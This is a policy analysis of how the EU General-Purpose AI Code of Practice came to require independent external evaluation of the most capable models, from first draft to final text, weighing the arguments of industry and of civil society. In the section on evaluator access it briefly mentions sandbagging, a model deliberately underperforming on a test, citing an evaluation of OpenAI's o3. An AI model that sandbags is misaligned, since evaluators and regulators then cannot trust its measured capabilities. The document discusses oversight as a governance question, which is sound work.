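# Industry and civil society on independent external evaluation in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

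## How the rule on outside evaluators changed from first draft to final text

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for complying with part of the European Union's AI Act. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform a wide range of tasks and are built into many products. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, after nine months of drafting. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most capable models. The rule on whether those companies must let outside experts test a model before release was among the chapter's most disputed points and changed with every draft.

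The EU AI Act covers testing only briefly. Article 55 places extra duties on providers (companies that develop a model and place it on the EU market) if their model carries systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. These providers must evaluate the model with up-to-date protocols, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The article took effect on 2 August 2025.

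Recital 114 of the EU AI Act mentions outside testing. A recital is an introductory passage that helps explain an EU law's articles but creates no duties of its own. Recital 114 calls for providers to "perform the necessary model evaluations", above all before a model first goes on the market. The evaluations should include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of models", and both sides of the later dispute base their arguments on the words that follow: "also, as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing".

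A company could not tell from these provisions alone how much testing is enough. The Act refers to standardised protocols, but harmonised European standards for these models did not yet exist, and the drafters described the Code as a bridge until they are available. Signing the Code brings less administrative burden and more legal certainty than other ways of showing compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). A provider that does not sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" under Article 55, for the Commission to assess. Even for a signatory, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

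Samwald and Bengio were among the independent experts who wrote the drafts. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, selected these experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The governance group, with Marietje Schaake as chair and Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs, handled outside evaluation. Around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The chairs also held separate workshops with providers, but did not plan additional ones for civil society until the last round.

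### November 2024: a duty with the conditions left open

Measure 17 of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was the simplest version of the rule. It would have required signatories, the providers that sign the Code, to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" of any model with systemic risk. The draft suggested the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as testers. It listed no exemptions, although the general commitment above the measure included the qualifier "as appropriate, especially for high severity tiers". It defined neither "sufficient" nor "appropriate", and much of the page was open questions about when testing before deployment would be counterproductive or unnecessary, who counts as a proper evaluator, and how the Code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

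The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out at the time that the AI Act did not yet provide for external audits of this kind. Two other provisions of the November draft made the measure look even stricter. Providers would have to set out in advance when a release would "require authorisation from external actors", which could include the AI Office. They would also have to send the AI Office their safety reports before making the decisions those reports supported. The draft gave the AI Office no veto, since each provider would write its own conditions. But a company reading the three provisions together could conclude that the AI Office would test its models, receive the results and possibly decide whether the models could be released.

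### December 2024: only where the provider cannot show that nothing has changed

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published on 19 December, made the open duty conditional. Under Commitment 16, a provider would need an outside evaluator (the draft's term is "external assessor") for a given systemic risk only in two situations. Either it could not offer sufficient evidence that its model posed no additional risk compared with models already on the EU market, or it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for instance because the work called for sensitive national security information. If a good-faith search found nobody suitable, the provider could rely on its own assessment and justify the lack of an outside evaluator in its Model Report, which gives the AI Office the provider's risk assessment and its reasons for going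 ahead.

The drafters explained the compromise in a note beneath the measure. Some respondents had asked for stricter requirements than the November draft's, others for an entirely voluntary commitment. Providers had objected that the field of evaluators "remains nascent", that outside assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure could lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime". In response, the drafters named the cases in which outside assessment is appropriate, an approach they called "in line with our interpretation of Recital 114". They answered the pre-approval objection by noting that the Model Report, which would include the evaluator's results, was due only at deployment. Providers could also reject an evaluator's conclusions, as long as they recorded the disagreement.

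This gave providers considerable discretion. A provider would be the first to judge whether its own evidence was "sufficient", a word the drafters had still not clearly defined. It could also compare its model with any systemic-risk model already on the EU market, including another company's. In principle, a company trailing a rival could cite the rival's release as grounds for skipping outside assessment of its own model.

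### March 2025: outside assessment by default

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reversed the rule. Under Measure II.11.1, outside evaluators would assess, before release, every systemic risk the provider had identified, unless an exemption applied. This was a smaller change than the one to what a provider had to show, because the December draft's main condition and the March draft's main exemption both depended on whether the new model added risk.

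A new model was exempt from external evaluation if it was "similarly safe as or safer than" a reference model that met four conditions. The reference had to be on the market already, have gone through the Code's risk process or predate 2 May 2025, and have no known material safety flaws. The provider also needed enough insight into the reference's architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The drafters assumed such insight only for the provider's own models and fully open-source ones, so a rival's closed model would rarely qualify. The new model had to score no higher than the reference on relevant state-of-the-art tests, add no modalities, capabilities or affordances, and raise no new risk scenarios. A separate exemption covered models "safely derived" from an earlier one.

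The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the changes because they made it harder for providers to "self-exclude" from outside assessment, but said the safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since November.

The European Commission's third draft also addressed several industry concerns. It delayed the duty until 2 November 2025 because providers still doubted that enough evaluators existed. A provider could reject an evaluator that would not protect its trade secrets, even if it then had no evaluator at all. Some respondents had been alarmed that the AI Office might act as an evaluator, and the drafters stressed that it need not, since signatories would choose among qualified candidates. A provider still had to use its best efforts to find an evaluator, for example through a public call open for at least two weeks. If the search failed, it had to count the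 missing assessment as added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, whereas the December draft had called only for a justification.

Earlier respondents had also complained that it was unclear what "sufficient" access or time meant. Measure II.4.11 gave details for both in-house and outside teams. Evaluators might need to fine-tune the model, read its chain of thought (the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering) or test it without safeguards, and in some cases inspect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Providers were to grant the lowest level of access that still allowed rigorous work. Having at least 20 business days could indicate that a team had enough time. Measure II.11.2 provided for a post-release research programme with free credits for non-commercial work on systemic risks.

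### July 2025: the final text

The last round of drafting ended almost ten weeks after its 2 May deadline. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), the chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but did not say which provisions they meant. The chapter keeps the March draft's default on outside evaluation, now in Appendix 3.5. In addition to running their own tests, signatories will ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" for each systemic risk. The systemic risks always include these four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A provider may identify others.

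Two exemptions remain. One applies if the model is a "similarly safe or safer model" for the risk, and the other if the provider has failed to appoint a qualified evaluator despite searching early and promptly notifying those it identified. The text gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The think tank interface had proposed the same period, four weeks, and wanted a failed search to be the only exemption. A provider relying on a failed search must, as in the March draft, account for the added uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

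The final text is stricter than the March draft in some ways and looser in others. It drops the delay until November 2025 and the separate exemption for safely derived models. However, the March draft had outsiders carry out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final text has them carry out only model evaluations and leaves the provider to judge how likely and how severe a harm would be. In March the fallback applied to signatories that "fail to identify" an assessor. It now applies to those that "fail to appoint" one, which on its face also covers a provider that found a candidate but could not agree terms.

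#### The similarly-safe test

The final rule depends mostly on Appendix 2 of the European Commission's final chapter, which sets out when a model is exempt from outside evaluation for a given risk. The provider starts with a "safe reference model", which is either a model that was on the market before the chapter was published or one that has been through the Code's full risk process and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The provider needs enough visibility into how the reference model works. It is presumed to have this for its own models and for any others on which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the parameters. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

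The new model then has to pass three checks against that reference:

- The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- On light-weight benchmarks, both of general capability and of capability specific to the risk, the new model scores no higher, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
- The provider knows of no other difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially raise the risk.

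The provider must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. If the reference model later stops counting as safe, the provider has six months to find another or do everything it had skipped.

A model released before July 2025 can thus serve as a reference although no outsider ever tested it under the Code. Because minor increases are allowed and the appendix has no rule against using an exempt model as the next reference, a series of small increases could in principle add up to a large one without an outside evaluation. The safety margin and the catch-all third check guard against this, and the provider is the first to apply them.

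#### Who the evaluators are and what they get

Under the European Commission's final chapter, an evaluator qualifies if it has significant expertise in the risk and experience in testing models, has proper information security, and agrees to protect commercial secrets if it needs access to them. Independence was the fourth qualification in the Commission's December draft, but it was gone from the list by March. The final chapter still requires it, because the glossary defines "independent external" as having "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates, and being free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions. If anything, this is firmer than December's "sufficient levels of independence".

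The signatory chooses the evaluator and must supply it with resources, but the glossary has no rule on when a fee becomes financial dependence. Treating every fee as dependence would rule out most commercial evaluators. A small firm that earns nearly all its income from one AI company is harder to classify. Earlier drafts let the AI Office recognise evaluators, which might have helped, but Appendix 3.5 does not provide for this.

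Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators get the same kind of support as in-house teams. Depending on the risk and the method, that can include access to the model's internal activations, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a "helpful-only" model not trained to refuse requests. They also get relevant information about training data and earlier results, an adequate computing budget and engineering help. The appendix again gives twenty business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. The provider may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's responses without the evaluators' express permission.

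#### After release

Measure 3.5 of the European Commission's final chapter sets a separate duty, meant to catch what the first round missed. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its chain of thought where there is one, and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Models that are similarly safe for the risk in question are exempt here too. Signatories must also publish their criteria for selecting applicants, which may be stricter for the version with the fewest mitigations.

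The measure also protects evaluators. A signatory may not retaliate, legally or technically, against those who meet five conditions, including not deliberately disrupting the service and not using findings as a threat. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, which may not delay or block publication for more than 30 business days (six weeks) unless a longer wait is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publishing the findings would raise the risk. The March draft set the limit at 30 days, and the December draft envisaged publication after a 60-day notice period.

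#### What the AI Office learns

Reporting requirements give the rest of the rule some force. Under Measure 7.4 of the European Commission's final chapter, a provider that skips outside evaluation must justify in its Model Report how one of the two exemptions applied. If an evaluator took part, the provider must explain its choice of evaluator and attach any available report, within existing confidentiality obligations and while leaving the evaluator in control of publication. Measure 7.3 adds a description of the access and resources the evaluator had, which the evaluator may instead send directly to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the provider describes whether and how the evaluator's input informed the decision to release.

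These measures do not oblige the provider to follow that input, and the AI Office does not approve the report before release. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can send most of it up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim version straight away. The interim version must give the reasons for proceeding, including the part evaluators played in the decision, but need not include the evaluators' own reports. The AI Office may therefore not see those reports until three weeks after the public has started using the model.

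### A worked example

Suppose a signatory has put Model A through a full risk process, submitted its Model Report to the AI Office and placed it on the market. It now wants to release Model B. The two models score the same on general benchmarks. Model A scores 41 points on tests of biological weapons knowledge and Model B scores 40. Model A scores 35 on tests of cyber offence and Model B scores 52. The company finds no change in the risks of loss of control or manipulation, no new biological scenario and no relevant difference in safeguards.

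Model B is then similarly safe on biological risk, so the company may skip outside evaluation for that risk. It still runs its own tests and must justify the comparison with Model A in the Model Report. The 17-point rise in cyber offence is not a negligible margin, so an independent external evaluator has to test Model B for that risk. If the company holds a public call for 20 business days and then gives the evaluator 20 more, the two steps take eight working weeks, which is why the text refers to searching early.

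Model B's scores on general benchmarks were only equal. If they had been clearly higher, as a new flagship model's usually are, Model B would have failed the benchmark check for every risk, and the company would have needed outside evaluators for biological risk too, even though the score there had not risen.

If the company searches for a cyber evaluator and finds none, it may still release Model B, but only if it judges the cyber risk acceptable after counting the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the release or hold the model back, and then reassess the risk. Once it judges the risk acceptable, it explains the failed search in the Model Report and releases the model. It must then give independent evaluators free access to Model B for work on cyber offence, so the first outside test may happen after the model is already in public use.

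## The industry case for keeping outside evaluation voluntary

The companies that opposed this rule wanted each provider to decide when an outside test was worth having. They did not object to outside evaluators as such, and some already worked with them. Trade groups argued much the same in public, in less detail and mostly on legal grounds. A few of these groups wanted the provisions deleted.

### Who objected, and when

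CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, criticized the second draft on the day it came out, even though that draft had made the November duty conditional. In *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), the association listed mandatory third-party assessment among ideas that EU lawmakers had "explicitly rejected" while negotiating the AI Act. It also warned of measures that "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models".

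Google followed in February 2025, when Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, called the Code a "step in the wrong direction", as Haeck reported in *EU rules for advanced AI are step in wrong direction, Google says* (2025). Walker cited third-party model testing as one example of a requirement that overreached, duplicated other rules or burdened industry.

After the third draft made outside assessment the default in March, two lobby groups complained to Euronews. Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe objected to "burdensome external risk assessments". Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, thought the draft "somewhat improved" but regretted that it still included "mandatory third-party risk assessment pre- and post-deployment" (Kroet, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*).

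In an open letter that spring, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe* (2025), national digital associations criticised "heavy and complicated requirements and reporting obligations". The letter never mentioned outside evaluation, so it is limited evidence that they opposed it. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* counted twelve signatories, while the copy on the Czech industry confederation's website lists fifteen. DigitalEurope, the sector's umbrella group in Brussels, is not among them.

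That confederation published a second, much blunter letter, dated 1 April 2025, alongside *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*. In it, eight associations from Central and Eastern Europe, three of which had also signed the open letter, asked the drafters to remove the provisions on independent external assessors. On 26 May, EuroISPA, which represents internet service providers, announced another joint statement in *Joint industry call for Putting Simplification into Action* (2025). In that statement, EuroISPA and its allies objected to "mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments".

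Other groups asked for less. Before the third draft appeared, the ETA (apparently the European Tech Alliance) wanted the Code to limit external assessments to appropriate cases, according to Agence Europe's *Future general purpose AI code of practice* (2025). The drafters could have said they were already doing that. Trade groups also disagreed about the final text in July. In *AI Act* (2025), CCIA Europe still found the safety measures "overly prescriptive and disproportionate" and gave external evaluations as its example. On the same day, Bitkom (2025), the German digital association and a signatory of the open letter, welcomed the chapter's greater freedom to choose methods. It complained about the open-ended search for new risks, vague duties and paperwork, but did not mention outside evaluation.

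### What the companies asked for in private

The most detailed version of the case is in papers that companies sent to German ministries, now published in Germany's public lobby register. Microsoft's German subsidiary, Microsoft Deutschland GmbH (entry R002153; Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025), sent the economy ministry comments on the code's second draft on 10 February 2025 and on the third on 8 April.

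In the April paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft proposed three changes to the rules on outside evaluators:

- External assessment would become "an optional risk assessment method rather than a requirement". The Code would encourage it before release only if the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor.
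- The Code would stop emphasising "white- or grey-box access", meaning full or partial sight of a model's internals. Providers could instead invite outsiders to contribute to in-house tests, or run bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.
- The Code would take a looser approach to evaluators' qualifications, because no standards yet existed for judging an evaluator's readiness and early criteria might exclude good candidates.

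Google Germany filed *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, which several providers wrote together. The paper went to the digital and transport ministry on 25 February 2025, according to the Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). It does not name the companies behind it. Some of its sentences match Microsoft's February comments, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, word for word, and it also uses EuroISPA's phrase about third parties. There are therefore probably fewer independent opinions than industry statements.

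The second draft set two conditions for outside assessment, possible added risk and a lack of in-house expertise, and either was enough. The providers' main amendment would have required both, and even then the Code would only encourage assessment. They also wanted the added risk to be "substantial". Under these changes, a large developer with its own biology and cyber teams would seldom be encouraged to seek outside assessment, however big the jump in its new model's capabilities. The most likely exception is work that needs classified information, such as some nuclear testing.

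Microsoft's April proposal had the same effect, but the two papers differed on who should count as an evaluator. The joint paper listed demanding qualifications, including robust security and "genuine impartiality and objectivity". Microsoft thought it too early to settle such criteria. Both positions served companies that wanted more control, because a provider can reject candidates under strict criteria and choose whom it likes under loose ones.

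### Whether the law allows a mandate

Nearly all of the critics argued that the Code went beyond the AI Act. Article 55 does not specify who must run the tests, and Microsoft argued that Recital 114 "explicitly allows providers to choose" between internal and external testing. The German internet industry association eco agreed, writing in its *Position Paper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* (2025) that the recital "merely stipulates the option of security testing by external experts". The association also objected on democratic grounds, arguing that the Act represents a negotiated balance of interests and that any additions should go through the legislature.

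The drafters relied on the recital's words "as appropriate", which they took as leave to specify the appropriate cases.

The recital leaves open who judges what is appropriate, so it does not settle the dispute. Recitals create no duties, so this one establishes neither a mandate nor a right for providers to choose. The industry reading is stronger against the third draft and the final text than against the second draft, because they make outside testing the default, with exemptions. That default presumes that outside testing is appropriate unless the provider can show otherwise, and nothing in the recital supports that presumption.

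CCIA Europe's claim that lawmakers considered and refused to mandate outside testing would strengthen its case if true, because a mandate they had refused should not return through a code. The association repeated the claim in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on its blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, but cited no vote or deleted text in either place. Even if lawmakers did refuse to impose outside testing on every provider by law, that would not necessarily bar it from a code that companies are free not to sign.

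CCIA Europe answered that if the Code demands more than the Act, signatories are worse off than companies that stay out, and the Code fails as a compliance tool. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on whether the AI Office also expects outside tests from non-signatories. If it does, companies gain nothing on this point by staying out.

### Too few evaluators, and immature tests

Microsoft's practical objection to a mandate, made in one sentence of its *Key Considerations*, was that "AI evaluation science and standards are nascent", competent outside assessors are few, and criteria for trusting their results are still being developed. On this view, a mandate would use scarce resources without a clear gain in safety. Microsoft did not say how many evaluators there are, but the drafters accepted the concern and had already recorded it in the second draft.

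They responded by exempting providers that search for an evaluator and find none. This addresses a shortage of evaluators, but not Microsoft's objection that the science is immature. A provider that finds an evaluator must still use one, even if nobody can say how far to trust the results. But Microsoft's objection also applies to in-house teams, which rely on the same science. Weak tests are a reason to trust every result less, including the provider's own, and a second team with different methods might catch what the first one missed.

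eco took a different line. Providers already have the expertise to evaluate their models, it argued, and it is in their own interest to minimise risks. The first half is plausible for the largest companies. The second half asks regulators to rely on the provider's incentives, which is where supporters of mandatory testing disagreed most.

### Approval by another name

According to the drafters, unnamed providers feared a de facto pre-approval regime. Their concern was presumably that if a company may not release a model until an outsider has tested it, the outsider's timetable and verdict could come to work like a licence, although the AI Act requires no licence for these models.

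The drafters responded in the second draft that a provider could overrule its evaluator as long as it recorded the disagreement. In their comments on that draft, the providers behind the joint position paper did not repeat the objection but objected to the documentation requirements instead. They wrote that providers should commit to considering outside reports "but not be required to report disagreements", and should justify their choice of assessor only if the AI Office asked. They also wanted to bar assessors from publishing results, arguing that publication could discourage companies from cooperating.

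Together these amendments would have left the AI Office with little way of knowing that an evaluator had raised an alarm. The drafters' answer on pre-approval works because the provider keeps the decision and someone else can see how it was made. The companies wanted to keep the decision without that outside scrutiny.

The fear is still partly justified despite this reply. A provider that overrides a critical evaluation has to explain its decision to the department that supervises it, and few companies would do that lightly. This pressures the provider to have a good answer, but it falls well short of a veto.

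### Trade secrets and model security

The companies sounded least willing to bargain over deep access. In the joint paper, they called the second draft's provisions on grey-box, white-box and "non-restrictive" access "a red line". They wanted to limit outside evaluators to an API, the interface through which software sends prompts to a model and receives its answers. In its February comments, Microsoft described the existing norm as giving "select assessors" access under strict guidelines, with security and confidentiality restrictions.

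The strongest form of the argument is that a developer cannot undo a leak of a model's weights. Each outside organisation with access to the internals gives thieves another target, probably one with a smaller security budget than the developer's. The eight Central and Eastern European associations extended the point to non-public versions of models. If one of these versions lacks safeguards, it would be useful to a criminal for the same reason it is useful to an evaluator.

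The providers warned that deep access might conflict with the Code's security commitment. They weakened this argument a little by asking the drafters, in the same paper, to delete two of that commitment's measures, on protecting stored weights and on controlling access to them. They reasoned that existing intellectual property rules already covered this, though such rules are an odd safeguard to rely on against theft.

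The Code addresses this concern by requiring evaluators to meet security and confidentiality conditions. Some risk remains, because promises of confidentiality cannot undo a leak, but it is smaller than the phrase "red line" suggests. A provider can let evaluators query a version of the model without safeguards, or read its chain of thought, on the provider's own servers without handing over the weights. The conflict is mainly over the minority of tests that require access to the model's internals.

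### Cost and delay

Google put this argument to German politicians in two briefings on 17 February 2025. It told the finance ministry, in *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, that mandatory third-party assessments risked "potentially exposing sensitive IP and creating bottlenecks". It told members of the Bundestag, in *AI Act Code of Practice*, that outside assessment would be compulsory at every step of AI development and that this contradicted the Act's risk-based approach. The second briefing overstated the current draft, which required an outside assessor before release only under the two conditions that the joint paper tried to merge.

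The finance ministry briefing also contains the recommendation "Independent testing should be preferred," but Google did not explain how this differed from the third-party assessment it opposed. Google may have been willing to let outsiders run tests but not judge whether the overall risk is acceptable. The final Code divides the roles in roughly this way, with evaluators testing the model and the provider assessing the risk, but nothing in the briefing shows that Google's request was the reason.

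Microsoft's concern about the burden was mainly that supporting an outside assessment takes staff away from the company's own safety measures. The joint paper also cited the burden of reporting on outside evaluations throughout a model's life, since providers that work with evaluators after release do not always do so on a regular schedule.

None of these papers contains an estimate of the money or time involved, so the objection is hard to weigh. The eight working weeks in the earlier worked example give a rough sense of the delay, which would be a real disadvantage for a company racing a competitor to release. Because similarly safe models are exempt, the delay would mainly affect models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors, which are also the ones a company is most eager to ship. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, disputed the economic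 premise, arguing that stringent outside assessment would provide the assurance needed to foster European AI innovation.

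## The case for requiring outside evaluation

Supporters of a mandate did not share eco's confidence that self-interest makes providers careful. Lisa Soder of the think tank interface and Amin Oueslati of The Future Society, a nonprofit focused on AI governance, published the fullest case for one in March 2025, shortly after the Code's third draft made outside assessment the default. They used "outside assessment" to mean a review of the provider's risk management as well as tests of the model, which is more than the final Code requires of outsiders.

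CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* reports that after the second draft, "long-termist organizations" (groups concerned with AI's effects on the far future) still wanted the code to require outside evaluation, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed.

### From self-testing to a mandate

The first argument for outside evaluation is that a company that profits from a release has a conflict of interest in judging whether it is safe. Soder and Oueslati cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as warnings. They thought the problem was worse for AI models because testers have so much discretion over method. A provider's own testers decide which attacks to try, how long to keep trying and what counts as a dangerous answer, and any of these choices can bias the result.

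Two of the three examples, Enron and Wirecard, don't fit this argument well, because both companies had outside auditors who approved their accounts for years. Those scandals are better evidence that an outside check fails when the checker is too close to the client. Boeing fits better, because the US aviation regulator had left much of the 737 MAX's safety certification to Boeing's own employees.

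Mandatory outside evaluation also has precedent in EU law, which already requires outside checks on medical devices and machinery. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them every year for very large online platforms. Soder and Oueslati asked how the most powerful AI models could be exempt when syringes and boilers need third-party assessment.

They also used the industry's innovation argument to support outside evaluation. They think Europe will gain more from using AI in its industries than from building the largest models. A carmaker is big enough to demand certificates from its suppliers, but a start-up that builds on a large company's model has to accept the terms on offer. If the provider does not pay for an independent check, each small customer carries the legal and reputational risk of an unchecked model.

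This argument answers the complaint about cost well, but only if customers can see the results. The public gets at most a summary of the Model Report, so a start-up might learn that outsiders had tested a model without learning enough to rely on it.

Finally, Soder and Oueslati argued that the shortage of evaluators, which Microsoft had cited against a mandate, was a reason to have one. They said guaranteed demand would bring new evaluators into the market and lower the price, and that smaller model developers would benefit most because they cannot hire every kind of expert themselves.

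They proposed requiring outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, and governments to fund those evaluators and build their own testing capacity.

Soder and Oueslati's rule had no exemption for models that add no risk. Read literally, it would have meant that scarce evaluators had to test minor updates as well as major releases, a drawback Soder and Oueslati did not discuss. The drafters' version seems better on this point.

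The Ada Lovelace Institute also supported outside assessment, calling it "a critical mechanism to ensure meaningful scrutiny". Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared general-purpose models to car engines, which regulators hold to a separate safety standard instead of relying on checks of each car. She said testing, monitoring and transparency would cost a small fraction of what a provider spends on computing power to train a covered model. She gave no figure but noted that few models were covered, about 25 at the time according to the research group Epoch AI.

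### How well the comparisons hold

EU law mostly reserves outside checks for riskier products. Makers of most machinery, and of the lowest-risk medical devices, may declare for themselves that a product complies. Soder and Oueslati therefore overstated the rule when they wrote that the EU requires external assessment in all safety-critical industries. The actual rule is still consistent with their case for requiring outside evaluation, since the Code's safety chapter covers only the most capable models.

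A bigger difficulty is that there is no agreed test or pass mark for AI models. Someone who certifies a boiler checks it against written requirements, such as the pressure it must withstand, so two competent certifiers should reach the same verdict. Torchio and Goodger (2025) write in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre paper, that the European standards bodies may need up to three years to write technical standards under the AI Act. Even *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, a Tech Policy Press proposal in favour of outside assessment, included defining who qualifies as an assessor and which methods to approve in its list of remaining tasks.

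The comparison with syringes and boilers is therefore weak support for certifying models now, but evaluators under the Code do not certify anything. Their work is closer to a second medical opinion, and it depends more on their competence and access than on a settled standard.

The DSA is therefore the better precedent, as Soder and Oueslati recognised. It imposed yearly outside scrutiny on the largest platforms while the field of assessors was still young. The early results are mixed, though. The platforms were subject to an audit requirement, but an initial analysis of their first risk reports found that they had concentrated on harms caused by users and paid less attention to harms arising from the design of their own services. The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, cited this analysis in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025).

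### Finding evaluators who are independent

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, has addressed the shortage of independent evaluators in detail in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written by its head of European policy, Risto Uuk. The paper concerns evaluations that the Commission carries out under the AI Act, not those that providers arrange under the Code. The practical problems are much the same, because both need evaluators who understand these models and do not depend on the companies that make them.

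The Commission had proposed to consider an expert's shared ownership, staff, resources and contracts with a provider over the previous 12 months. Uuk found this too narrow because it left out research funding, free computing power and seats on advisory boards, all of which can make an evaluator reluctant to offend a company. He contrasted the 12-month period with the three years over which the European Medicines Agency reviews its experts' employment in the drug industry.

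But Uuk also accepted that the pool of qualified people "remains very limited". Until August 2028, he would let experts move straight from an AI company into evaluation if they cut their current ties. After that, stricter rules on past ties would apply. In both periods, evaluators could not join a provider for 12 months after an evaluation, to prevent them from writing favourable reports in the hope of a job. Uuk thus concedes part of Microsoft's point about the shortage but still requires outside evaluation. His proposal is also more precise than the Code's ban on financial dependence.

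Uuk wanted outside evaluators to have deeper access to models, while the providers wanted to limit them to an API. He pointed to a test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent evaluator. METR had warned that its setup could not reliably catch sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. According to Uuk, detecting this would have required access to the model's internal reasoning. The example is good evidence for showing evaluators the chain of thought, but weaker evidence for giving them the weights, which Uuk also wanted the Commission to be able to demand.

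### Who chooses the risks

In its March 2025 paper, CDT welcomed the third draft's rule on outside assessment and wanted to keep it, but noted that assessors had to examine only the systemic risks that the provider had identified. They did not have to check whether the provider had left any out, so even a fully independent evaluator may miss a risk.

The third draft of the code moved risks to fundamental rights, including large-scale illegal discrimination, to a list that providers only had to consider. CDT, the Ada Lovelace Institute, The Future Society and others protested in *Civil society's urgent warning*, a joint letter that spring to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Among the six consequences the letter lists is that outside assessments would lose some of their potential benefit, because a shorter list of risks from the provider would narrow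 their scope.

A provider could decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, then hire excellent evaluators for cyber offence and biological weapons, give them everything they ask for and publish their findings. It would have fully complied with the rule on outside evaluation, even though nobody outside had tested whether the model treats job applicants differently by ethnicity. Better access or stricter independence rules would not help, because the provider ruled out discrimination as a systemic risk before the evaluators started work.

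The final text closes only part of this gap. Providers must now consider whether risks beyond the four compulsory ones, including risks to fundamental rights, are systemic. But they still decide this themselves, and outsiders evaluate the model only for the compulsory risks and any others the provider judges systemic. Torchio and Goodger wanted a future revision to add discrimination to the compulsory risks.

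### What Members of the European Parliament asked for

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) explicitly asked for outside assessment in December 2024. Brando Benifei, who had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, reported to colleagues on behalf of a working group he co-chaired. According to Stieffatre, in *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*, the group wanted the second draft to require providers to have an independent expert assess systemic risks and their mitigation. A week later, the second draft made outside assessment conditional instead.

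The better-known letter of March 2025, Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025), *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, concerns the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy and does not mention outside evaluation. Its signatories objected that this assessment had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", called the reinterpretation of the Act "dangerous, undemocratic", and asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary. It is often described as a letter from seven MEPs, as in Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but its eight signatories were five sitting MEPs, two former ones, and Carme Artigas, who had negotiated the Act for the member states under Spain's presidency.

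Benifei and colleagues protested against a code that did less than the Act, arguing that a code must not rewrite what the legislators had agreed. This legal argument could also help opponents of required outside evaluation, since CCIA Europe and eco used the same principle to object to a code that, in their view, went further than the Act.

Benifei told Meyer (2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*) that he was hopeful after meeting the AI Office's experts on the day the letter went out. But by July he and other MEPs were complaining again. In written questions to the Commission, they attacked "the last-minute removal of key areas", such as public transparency, and weaker provisions on risk assessment and mitigation (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*). They also asked why most providers had reportedly seen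 the full final draft when Parliament had not been consulted (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The complaint about risk assessment could cover outside evaluation, but neither Bertuzzi nor Andrews mentions a question specifically about that.

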